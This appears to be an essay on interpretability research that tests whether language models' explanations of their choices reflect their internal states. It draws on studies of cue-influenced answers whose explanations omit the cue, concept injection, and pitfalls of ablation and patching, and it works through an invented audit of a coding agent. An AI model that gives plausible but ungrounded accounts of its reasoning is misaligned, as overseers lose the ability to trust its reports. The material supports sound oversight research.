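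In the bake sale example, the ambiguity may have mattered only in combination with the men's wealth. The question was still ambiguous after the researchers removed the wealth, yet GPT-4o often named one of the men, so the ambiguity alone was not enough to make it answer "undetermined" consistently. The experiment still needed would keep the wealth but make clear which man was incompetent. If GPT-4o then named that man, the ambiguity was also necessary, and its explanation was true but incomplete. If it still answered "undetermined", the ambiguity made no difference.

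A stated reason can also be real but minor. Suppose that in Macbeth's choice, ceiling height contributes 60 to the margin in favour of the chosen condo, natural light contributes 5, and noise contributes −20, for a total of 45. Making the condos equal in natural light lowers the margin only to 40, while making them equal in ceiling height lowers it to −15 and reverses the choice. "I rejected the other condo because it had less natural light" names a factor that counted against that condo but didn't decide the choice. "Partly because" would be accurate. If the model calls natural light its *main* reason, a researcher has to test that by comparing the effect of natural light with the effects of the other attributes.

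A reason may also affect the choice through a different option from the one the agent names. The other services might lead the agent to look for a settings file specific to this service, which favours editing that file without counting against the shared one. Removing the other services would still switch the agent's choice to the shared file, so its report would correctly explain why it made one edit rather than the other. But an engineer would probably conclude from the report that the agent sees the other services as a reason against changing the shared file.

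The odds of editing the shared file versus asking the user can show whether the other services counted against the shared file or only made the service's own file more attractive. In the table of probabilities, these odds start at 1.5 to 1. They rise to about 7.5 to 1 in the first case and stay the same in the second. In a real model, changing one option may alter how the model evaluates the others, so a direct test is useful. The researcher can make the service's own file read-only and vary the number of services that use the shared one. If the agent edits the shared file just as often when many services use it, their use of it was probably never an objection.

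## Testing whether the report depends on the process it describes

Suppose the tests so far all support the agent's report that it considered editing the shared file and rejected that option because of the other services. The report is then true, but the model may still have guessed it. When the engineer asks why it left the shared file alone, the model can read the project, the edit and the question, and the other services are the obvious reason to give. A stranger with the same transcript would probably give the same reason.

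A report is true if it matches what happened before the edit, but the model may have produced it without access to what happened. Let T be the visible text, H the internal states behind the choice, and R the report. A guess depends only on the visible text, so R = f(T). A grounded report also depends on the internal states, so R = g(T, H), and it would have been different if the state it describes had been different.

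A model can be right about its reasons most of the time by guessing. Suppose 80% of agents that leave a shared file alone do so because other services use it, and the other 20% do so because the user named a different file. A model that always cites the other services is right 80% of the time without any access to how the decision was made. It is wrong whenever the real reason was the user's wording. Engineers most need to know about these cases, because an agent that goes by the user's wording would edit a heavily used file if the user named it by mistake.

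### Justifying a choice one didn't make

People also give convincing explanations without access to how they chose. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked participants which of two female faces they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen picture and asked for their reasons. In 3 of the 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to give them the rejected face instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants did not notice 87% of these swaps at the time, an effect called choice blindness.

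Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had, so those features cannot have been why they chose the other face. Others mentioned features that the face in their hands did not have, which they may have remembered from the face they had really chosen. A listener would have struggled to tell explanations of real choices from explanations of swapped ones, since *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that the two did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity.

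The trick changed the apparent choice but not the process that led to the real one. If people's explanations had depended mainly on that process, they would have objected far more often. However, people may register a swap without mentioning it, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence of this from pupil size and behaviour. The swap experiment shows that people can produce a plausible explanation without remembering the choice, but not that they always guess when they explain their real choices.

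### Changing the state but not the text

With a language model, researchers can reverse the test by changing the process and leaving the apparent choice alone. They record a run in which the agent edits the service's own file, and keep every visible word the same, including the edit and the engineer's question. At the positions before the edit, they replace the internal state representing the stated reason, "other services use it", with one from a run in which the user's wording decided the choice. A grounded report should now cite the user's wording, while a guess should stay the same because the text has not changed.

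Changing the prompt would not show whether the report depends on the process it describes. If the researchers delete the other services from the project, the agent's choice and its report may both change, but the report could have changed in direct response to the project description. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* calls this problem "causal bypassing", Morris and Plunkett's term for cases where an intervention produces an accurate report without acting through the internal state.

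Lindsey (2026) ran a test of this kind on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. This alone is weak evidence that the model remembered what it had meant to say, because anyone could see that the word didn't fit.

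Lindsey then added a representation of "bread" to the activations at positions before the reply, without changing the text. Claude Opus 4.1 apologized less often and sometimes said that it had intended the word, inventing an explanation of why it had come to mind. The same injection after the reply had no similar effect, so what the model said about its intention depended on its earlier activations. What it said was still false, because the model had not produced the word. Access to the earlier activations is therefore not enough to make a report true, and a report can also be true without such access.

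Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, so a model that infers its state from its own earlier output doesn't qualify. The model must also represent the state as its own. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" without meeting this fourth condition, because it may simply be producing the word it was pushed towards. Lindsey did not demonstrate the fourth condition directly.

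The condition about earlier output matters for agents that write out their reasoning. If the agent wrote "other services use this file" before the edit and repeats it afterwards, the later report may only be a copy. A copy can still be useful, but it is no better evidence than the transcript.

### A cue that explanations leave out

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether explanations depend on a cause the researcher had planted. The questions were multiple-choice items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each began with the claim that a domain expert had concluded the answer was (X), which was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of answering X from about 22% by 64 to 68 percentage points.

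The models then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because". In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the expert. In the fourth, 6.4% did. When an explanation left out the expert, the model may have written it without using the cue, or the cue may have influenced it without being mentioned.

To distinguish these, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed at X and compared each prompt with one in which the expert named a different wrong option, X′. If the explanation has causal access to the cue, replacing the internal representation of the first cue with that of the second should move the explanation towards what the model would write under the second. It should also do so by more than a matched control:

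specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

Here I_C is the intervention on the cue's representation, I₀ is the control, and Δ is the change in the probabilities for the explanation's first token. A Δ of 1 is as large as the effect of changing the expert's option in the prompt.

The study applied this standard to three common kinds of evidence. One kind is a small set of components that carries most of the cue's effect on the explanation. Some components matter for writing any fluent text, so the study compared the best components with a random set of the same kind from the same layers. The best components had to recover at least twice as much of the effect as the random ones, but they recovered only 1.85 times as much. The method did work on a large effect in earlier tests with a different cue, where 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the *answer*.

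Another method copies activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. This moved the explanation by 0.194, but activations from a run with the other cue moved it by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, whichever cue they carried, so it is little evidence that information about the cue carried over.

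The main method looked for a direction that represents the cue. It treats the activation for question i and cued option c as

h_ic = α_i + β_c + ε_ic

where α_i belongs to the question, β_c to the option the expert named, and ε_ic is noise. Subtracting the activations for the two versions of a question removes α_i and leaves β_X′ − β_X plus noise. By combining many questions, Eftekharizadeh estimated a direction v for each pair of options. On questions left out of the fitting, these estimates predicted the differences with an R² of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

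Eftekharizadeh then intervened on the activation at the end of the original question, either erasing its component along v or replacing that component with its value under the other cue. The two controls for each intervention were a random direction with the statistical shape of typical activations and a direction fitted the same way as v, but with scrambled labels for which option the expert had named. An effect that the scrambled-label direction also produces cannot be evidence that the cue's identity matters. To pass, v had to have a clear effect, and the controls had to reproduce less than half of it, even at the upper end of the 95% interval.

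| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that follow the cue (points) | 68.3 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 29.7 |
| R² for the cue's direction | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Largest clear effect, as a share of really changing the cue | None | 0.01% | 0.28% | 0.05% |
| Result | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass when replacing, not when erasing |

The results for Llama-3.2-3B show why the scrambled control matters. Erasing the cue's direction clearly affected the explanation, and did so more than erasing the random direction in all three repetitions. But erasing the scrambled direction, with edits of about the same size, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Many studies would have concluded from the random control alone that the explanation used the cue.

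Erasing two directions of equal length can remove very different amounts from an activation, so the size of the edits has to be checked separately. In the one test that passed, Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue's component in Llama-3.2-1B, and the edits were roughly three times as large as those for the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those for the random one. The cue's direction may have had more effect only because its edits were larger. Changing the expert's option also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer, so even passing with edits of equal size would not show which of these two changes had mattered.

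Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failures only that access is "not established". The failures don't show that the explanations ignored the cue. Each intervention with the fitted direction changed one position at one layer, chosen because the cue was easiest to read there. The model may use the cue at several positions at once, or in a form that a single direction can't capture. The expert's sentence also stayed in the prompt, so the model could still attend to it while writing its explanation. The edits were weak, and in one run on Llama-3.2-3B, 1,987 of 2,010 measurements on the written explanations showed no effect.

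The study also has a parallel with choice blindness, because on questions where a model had resisted the cue, the prompt asked it to justify an answer it had not given. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7% of the items where it had resisted the cue and 3.1% of those where it had followed it. The other two models in the main comparison showed no such gap. If the pattern is real, some models may mention influences they rejected more often than those they followed, but Eftekharizadeh treats the result as exploratory.

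### Reports that follow the prompt

A report that is accurate in one setting may still come entirely from the prompt. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) shows formally that, unless someone intervenes on the model's internal state, a process that uses only the prompt can produce the same reports, with the same probabilities, as a process grounded in that state. Researchers can distinguish the two only by changing either the state or the surrounding evidence without changing the other.

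The paper changed the evidence. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to say how they would answer a question if researchers steered them towards one of four states: joy, anger, fear or calm. Some prompts included example answers produced under the wrong steering, such as anger when the question was about joy. The researchers measured

pull = S(R, Y_wrong) − S(R, Y_named)

where S is the overlap in content words, Y_wrong is the answer the model gives under the wrong steering, and Y_named is its answer under the steering named in the question. A positive pull means that the report is closer to the wrong answer.

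Without examples, the pull was slightly negative in all three models, from −0.025 to −0.012. With four wrong examples, it rose to between 0.030 and 0.114, although the question still named the same intervention. These shifts are modest, since an answer produced under the named steering itself has a pull of −0.75 to −0.96, and the largest shift, in Llama-3.1-8B, was about 14% of the possible range. The pull also depended on how the examples were labeled. Gemma-2-9B had a pull of 0.094 when the prompt made it assign the wrong examples to the named intervention, and −0.016 when it assigned them correctly.

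The models that gave these reports were not being steered, so they had no past state to recall. The result shows that their predictions about a hypothetical state follow the examples in the prompt, but not that they would ignore a state they had been in. A researcher could still use the method on the coding agent by adding notes in which other agents rejected shared files because the files were read-only. If the agent then gives that reason for its own earlier choice, its report probably depends on the notes.

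Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, found a related effect in GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and with each action they rated how aversive their state was from 1 to 7. One tool was described as clearing "processing strain" but did nothing. After the models used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although the task was still impossible. A tool with a neutral description had less effect.

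As Szeider acknowledges, the description might have changed an internal state that the ratings then accurately reflected. Any change to the text also changes the activations, so experiments that vary only the prompt can't rule this out.

### Noticing an injected concept

The best-known evidence for access comes from concept injection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for prompts like "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

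Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors also didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

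Detecting an injection and naming the concept may be separate abilities. Lindsey considers the naming less surprising, because a model with an injected concept tends to talk about that concept whatever the question. 商傳媒's *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two follow-up studies that support this distinction. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, and neither model reported an injection when there was none. In the other study, which examined the underlying mechanism, Lindsey and coworkers found that detection develops during the training that turns the original model into a chatbot, and that naming seems to rely on a different process.

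This matters for rejected alternatives because a report about the shared file has to identify the option the agent considered. The agent could notice that something unusual happened without knowing which option that was. It could also name the right option only because of a lingering tendency to mention the file.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing memory by injecting concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied any injection in its replies, but its intermediate layers contained a clear detection signal that faded towards the final layers. When the prompt accurately explained how introspection might work in such models, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to an earlier state, since a different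 prompt may elicit the information.

### Which part of a concept reaches the report

A model can report some representations of a concept more easily than others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The model chose soccer, but when they swapped the Jacobian-lens vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" in its activations, it said "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

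The researchers then split ordinary concept vectors, made with Lindsey's method, into a part that a combination of 16 lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part contained only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, succeeded in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers also held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values.

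If this holds more widely, a model could reject an option and be unable to report it, because the state representing that option lies mostly outside the reportable part. An agent might then deny, more or less sincerely, that it ever considered the shared file. But the comparison partly reflects how the lens works. Researchers build its vectors from their average effect on the words a model produces, so we would expect these directions to control reports better than others. The stronger finding is that such a small part of an ordinary concept vector accounts for nearly all of its effect on the report.

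These swaps changed the item the model was about to name, so they don't test memory. A second experiment comes closer to doing so. The researchers injected a lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", only at positions in the user's message. They began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model name the thought. It named the injected concept in most trials, but the injection did not make it say the word elsewhere in the reply. An earlier state can therefore affect a later report at the point where the model describes that state.

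### Simpler explanations

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that evidence of this kind is not yet enough to show introspection. A test of introspection should be impossible to solve from the input alone, and it should distinguish representing a state from reacting to it. In one earlier experiment, models had learned to predict labels based on their own hidden states, but classifiers that saw only the input predicted the labels equally well. In another, models could not reliably tell tampering with their activations from changes to their input, so they may be detecting anomalies in general.

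In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) ran more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, asking them whether their own computation had changed. The models scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet in two of them, probes could detect the change from the activations with an accuracy of 95.8% and 75.0%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but the confidence it gave carried some information, scoring 0.647. Information about the change was present but didn't reach the answer, which parallels the covert detection in the choice-blindness research.

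The most recent overview, *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), published on December 4, is also sceptical. Shiller repeated existing concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. Shiller leaves the question open because only developers can examine the internals of the most plausible candidates for introspection, and concludes that researchers with that access now have to show that their models really are different.

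That is a fair conclusion for concept injection. Small open models may lack an ability that larger ones have, so Ferrara's result doesn't refute Lindsey's, but a 20% success rate in a model that outsiders can't examine is weak evidence. These objections apply less to Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread", because the model did not have to notice an intervention and the timing of the injection determined whether it had an effect. A simple check for whether a reply fits the earlier activations could explain the result, but even that check would make the model's claim depend on its earlier state.

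### Training models to report on themselves

If the activations contain the information but the report doesn't reflect it, training might connect the two. Ferrara tested a model fine-tuned to report interventions on its activations. It correctly classified all 100 runs with an intervention and all 100 without one, although its training had not included the directions used. Plunkett and colleagues had similar but weaker success when they trained GPT-4o to report how much weight it gave to each attribute of a condo.

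*Introspective Interpretability* proposes training of this kind as a general way to understand models. Researchers would train the model to explain itself instead of training a separate system to interpret it from outside. The post describes this as an early research agenda that still needs validation. It lists predictability as one expected benefit, because training a model to be faithful to short explanations should also make its behaviour simpler.

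That benefit complicates the test, because training can make reports more accurate by changing either the report to fit the process or the process to fit the report. An agent trained to behave as it says it does may start to avoid shared files because other services use them. An engineer would welcome this change, but the change would not show that the agent could report why it had made a choice before the training.

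Training a model to report rejected alternatives also requires correct answers to train on. These are easy to get in concept injection, since the researchers know what they injected. To get them for rejected alternatives, researchers would first have to intervene on each run to establish which options the model considered and why it rejected them. Otherwise, they could end up rewarding the explanations that sound best, which would make the model better at guessing.

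### From an injected concept to a rejected option

Detecting an injected concept is much easier than recalling a rejected option. Researchers inject a strong, unusual signal and usually ask about it while it is still present, after telling the model that there may be something to find. A rejected option arises in the normal course of the model's work, and its signal may be weak, or the model may have suppressed it long before anyone asks. The report also has to describe a sequence of events and their cause, such as "I considered editing the shared file and rejected it because other services use it", rather than just a concept like "the shared file".

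An experiment could bridge this gap by replacing the runner-up in an agent's choice without changing the visible text. Suppose a project has a shared file and a deployment script, and the agent could raise the timeout in either one, but it prefers the service's own file. The researchers would do the following:

1. Find runs in which the agent chooses the shared file when they suppress the service's own file, and similar runs in which it chooses the script.
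2. Take a run in which the shared file is the runner-up. Before the commitment point, replace the states for both alternatives with those from a run in which the script is the runner-up.
3. Check that the agent still edits the service's own file, but would now choose the script if that edit were suppressed.
4. Stop intervening, and ask which alternative the agent came closest to choosing, without naming any.

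If the report is grounded, the agent should become more likely to name the script and less likely to name the shared file. If the report is a guess, it should not change, because the project, the edit and the question are the same. Researchers should record the probabilities of both answers, since the agent can still read the whole project and may partly reconstruct its original choice from it.

Several controls would make a positive result convincing. A replacement built from scrambled labels, with changes of the same size, would show how much of the effect is unrelated to which option came second. Making the replacement only after the agent's edit would show whether the timing matters, as it did for "bread". The most important control would use the state from a run in which the agent read the script only to answer a question about it. If this makes the agent name the script just as often,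 the model is probably reporting whichever file is prominent in its activations, whether or not it considered editing it.

Testing the stated reason requires a separate version of the experiment. The researchers would keep the shared file as the runner-up but replace the state for "other services use it" with the state for "the user named another file", then ask the agent why it rejected the shared file. If the agent still cites the other services, its reason may be a guess even though its memory of the option is real.

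A negative result would mean little unless the same method had first worked for the option the agent chose. The researchers would also need to try several ways of asking, given how much changing the prompt affected the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied.

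## A complete test of one report, and how it can mislead

An audit of the agent's sentence about the shared file would apply all these tests to a single run. The example below applies the internal standard to the sentence's four claims, then checks whether the report depends on the process it describes. All figures for the agent are invented.

### The audit

The researchers go back to a point shortly before the agent committed to an edit. From there they continue the run 100 times under each condition, with different random draws, so the results concern the run that the agent described. With no intervention, the agent edits the service's own file in 90 runs, asks the user in 8 and edits the shared file in 2, so by that point it was clearly unlikely to edit the shared file.

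At this point, a probe trained on other projects detects a state for editing the shared file. The probe gave 4 false alarms in 100 test runs where an agent read a similar file only to answer a question about it, so the edit was probably present as an option.

To test whether it competed, the researchers suppress the winner, the edit to the service's own file. With the state for the shared-file edit frozen at its original value, the agent edits the shared file in 58 runs. With that state removed, it does so in 12. Removing a matched control instead gives 55, so general disruption doesn't explain the drop. The difference between 58 and 12 is 46 points, and its 95% interval is

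(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and n is the number of runs in each condition. This gives

0.46 ± 1.96 √(0.58 × 0.42/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) = 0.46 ± 0.12

or about 34 to 58 points. The interval allows only for chance variation between runs. It would look just as good if the researchers had found the wrong state or used a misleading intervention.

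To test the stated reason, the researchers leave the winning option alone and remove the state that represents "other services use it". They freeze the state for the shared-file edit so that the removal can't create that option. The agent then edits the shared file in 41 runs, compared with 9 under a matched control intervention, which is fitted with scrambled labels and checked for size. The difference is 32 points, with an interval of about 21 to 43. With no intervention, the agent edits the file in 2 runs. Using that as the baseline would have given a difference of 39 points, but almost any intervention of this kind would produce 7 of those points.

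The agent still edits the service's own file in 50 of the runs with the reason removed. The other services counted against editing the shared file, but they may not have been decisive, because 41 and 50 are too close to tell which edit is now more likely. "Partly because" would be safer wording.

To test access, the researchers keep every visible word the same, including the edit, and remove the state for the shared-file edit from the positions before the visible edit. They then ask the agent which alternatives it considered, without naming any. It reports rejecting the shared file in 93 runs normally and in 88 with the state removed, a difference of 5 points with an interval of about −3 to 13. The report hardly changes, even though the removal seems to work, since it made a large difference in the competition test.

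The tests support the content of the report but do not establish that the agent had access to how it made the choice. An engineer can rely on the report's account of this choice because the researchers tested it. The agent's next report of this kind gains little credibility, because the agent may have guessed correctly this time.

A dependence that hasn't been established may still exist. To argue that the report doesn't depend on the state, the researchers would have to decide in advance how small a drop is negligible, say 10 points, and then run an equivalence test. At the usual 5% level, the test passes only if the 90% interval lies between −10 and 10. Here the interval runs from about −2 to 12, so the test fails. Ferrara had enough data, 11,216 pairs of trials, to pass an equivalence test. It showed that models' ability to report a change in their own computation exceeded guessing by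 less than 0.0015, on a scale where guessing is 0.5.

### How other results would change the verdict

The table shows what the researchers could conclude about each claim from different results. These figures are also invented. Unless labeled otherwise, each is the number of runs out of 100 in which the agent edits the shared file.

| Claim | Supports it | Counts against it | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
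| The model represented the edit | The probe detects it before the commitment point | No detection by a probe that finds 95% of known rejected options | No detection by a probe of unknown sensitivity |
| The edit competed | Winner suppressed: 58 with the edit's state frozen, 12 with it removed | Winner suppressed: 3 with the edit's state frozen, 57 with it free to change | Winner suppressed: 58 with the edit's state frozen, 55 with it removed |
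| It lost | 2 with no intervention | The agent tried this edit first and the system refused it | 45 with no intervention |
| Other services' use of the file made it lose | 41 with this reason removed, 9 with the control | 3 with this reason removed, 61 with the user's wording removed instead | 41 with this reason removed, 38 with the control |
| The report depends on the edit's state | Reports fall from 93 to 31, but only to 90 with the control | Reports fall from 1,860 to 1,840 in 2,000 runs each | Reports fall from 93 to 88 |

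If the agent chooses to edit the shared file only when the state for that option is free to change, the option arose after the researchers removed the winning one, as in network 2 of the constructed example. The report would then be false, whatever the test of the reason showed. Figures of 58 and 55 would suggest that the researchers edited the wrong state or that there is a second copy of the right one. If the agent edits the shared file in 45 unedited runs, chance may explain why it didn't do so in this one.

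Results that count against a claim also have limits. In the 2,000-run example, the 90% interval is roughly 0 to 2 points, so the report barely depends on the state the researchers removed, though it might still depend on a copy of that state elsewhere.

If reports fell from 93 to 31 but the edit had never competed, the agent would be drawing on a real internal state and misdescribing that state's role.

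### Compensation after an ablation

Removing a state can change less than it should because other parts of the model make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, and late MLP layers, which normally held that answer back, held it back less.

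Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score and ΔDE is the change in what the ablated component adds to that score directly. If a component directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score ended up higher than before the ablation.

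In the audit, self-repair could make a true report look false. When the researchers suppress the edit to the service's own file, later components might restore it, and the shared file would then seem never to have competed. The researchers can check for this by comparing how much they removed directly with how much the agent's preference changed. If they removed a lot and the preference barely changed, that suggests self-repair, and the negative result is then only weak evidence that the report is false.

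Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts don't respond to damage at all. Some neurons constantly push against a signal in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakens their opposition. To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four models judge statements true or false, and varied the one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect. They set each neuron's activation to

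a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the midpoint between its values on a statement and on the opposite version, and Δ is the second value minus the first. A dose λ of 1 leaves the activation alone, 0 removes the difference between the two versions, and −1 swaps in the value from the opposite version.

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later neurons and directions. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contributions of 68 changed roughly in a straight line with the dose, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The contribution of a backup that switches on only after damage would have stayed flat and then jumped. This is good evidence for a standing counterweight in that task, but Ahmad and colleagues had chosen neurons and directions connected with words for truth and falsity. Rushing and Nanda studied general text and thought a single explanation unlikely. Their noisier results may well have several causes.

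The dose scale also shows how the word "removed" can mislead. Suppose the activation for "other services use it" is 8 in this project and 4 in a matched project where no other service uses the file. The midpoint is 6, so setting the activation to 0 is a dose of −3, three times as far past the midpoint as the matched project. The audit should instead use 4 and some values between 4 and 8. The result is much more convincing if the number of edits to the shared file rises steadily as the activation falls from 8 to 4 than if it jumps only at 0.

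### Edits outside the normal range

An intervention can put a model into a state that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common methods do this, and that such a state can lead the model to the expected answer through the wrong computation.

In their example, a small network has three hidden units and chooses class A if the units' total is above zero. Only the first or second unit is active in ordinary class A examples, and no unit is active in ordinary class B examples. When they added the average difference between the classes to one class B example, the total rose to 0.5 and the network chose A. All of that 0.5 came from the third unit, which is inactive in every ordinary example of either class. The intervention therefore changed the network's choice without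 showing how the network normally recognizes class A.

The 41 runs in which the agent edits the shared file could have a similar cause. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that measuring how far an edited activation lies from normal ones is an unreliable way to check. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which successful interventions depended on those pathways. In one task, the models had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with the right pronoun. In this task, distance from the nearest normal activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying the successes that depended on hidden pathways, where 0.5 is guessing. Those successes were usually closer to normal than the genuine ones.

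Liu and Chen instead looked at what happens after the edit. They restricted each later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This measure scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their usual ranges. When the pathway used an unusual combination of normal values, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

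In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of standard interventions' successes depended on out-of-range activity, for any method and task. This is some reassurance about ordinary patching, but the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that stayed within normal ranges, so it would miss most problems of that kind.

The researchers auditing the agent can remove the reason and apply the restriction at the same time, using ranges from ordinary runs in which agents edit shared files. If the count stays near 41, out-of-range neurons are not causing the excess over the control. If it drops to around 9, that excess is gone, and the result is no longer evidence for the stated reason.

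### The dispute over subspace patching

The audit changes only part of each activation, such as the subspace (a set of directions) that represents the stated reason. Researchers often find such a subspace by training a patch to change the model's answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace found this way can activate a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs.

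In their simplest example, a network turns an input x into three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The value h₁ varies with x but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so only h₃ carries x to the output. Patching a run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5, along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally, changes the hidden values to 3, 2 and 1. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if h₃ had been patched, even though h₃ is unchanged.

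They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences by naming who receives something. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone, the right answer is Mary. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to reverse the effect of the order of the names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP layer strengthened the preference by 8%.

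In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that removing the ineffective part can also make a good direction fail the test. In the small network, removing that part from h₃ lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, even though h₃ is the value the network uses. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patches in MLP layers made the model choose the other name in at most 4.2% of cases. In their view, such results reflect how networks spread information over many neurons and are not illusions.

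Wu and colleagues are right that this test can't settle the matter alone, but their objection doesn't remove the separate evidence from the comparison with the whole layer. If the layer normally helped to convey the order of the names, patching all of it should have weakened the preference, unless two real effects cancelled out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that possibility but think it unlikely. They also argue that we should expect a low rate of changed answers when several components share a task.

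*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how part of an activation can have more effect than the whole. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Training that rewards large effects tends to find such parts. In one example, a learned direction moved a model's judgement of a film review three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect of the whole.

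Training can also favour planted pathways directly. In the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained patches on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their usual ranges. Between 81% and 100% of the successful patches worked mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual later activations cut that share to under 5%.

For the audit, the researchers should also patch the whole activation at the same position, using a matched project in which no other service uses the file. If the agent then edits the shared file in only 6 runs, compared with 41 when they patch just the learned part, the training method probably caused much of the effect. This comparison can't replace the main test, because the whole activation also contains the state for the shared-file edit, which the main test holds fixed.

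### Results that depend on the layer or method

Two reasonable interventions on the same step can lead to different conclusions. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B uses its written steps when it adds three-digit numbers. The model might write "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the next result became 641.

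In the step they studied most closely, the model followed the changed number in 21.1% of cases, so it seemed mostly not to use its written work. When they froze its attention using patterns from normal runs on other sums, it followed the change in 73.3% of cases. Freezing attention with patterns from runs that also contained a changed number gave 14.7%, so freezing alone doesn't explain the increase. The model mostly followed the change when the researchers patched it in at layers 5 to 19, but usually kept the original result when they patched earlier or later layers.

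Kang and colleagues conclude that the model detects the altered number in its early layers and then relies on it less. But neither percentage is simply correct. The lower one includes the model's reaction to the experiment. The higher one comes from a model that can't redirect its attention when something looks wrong, though the model may do so in ordinary runs too.

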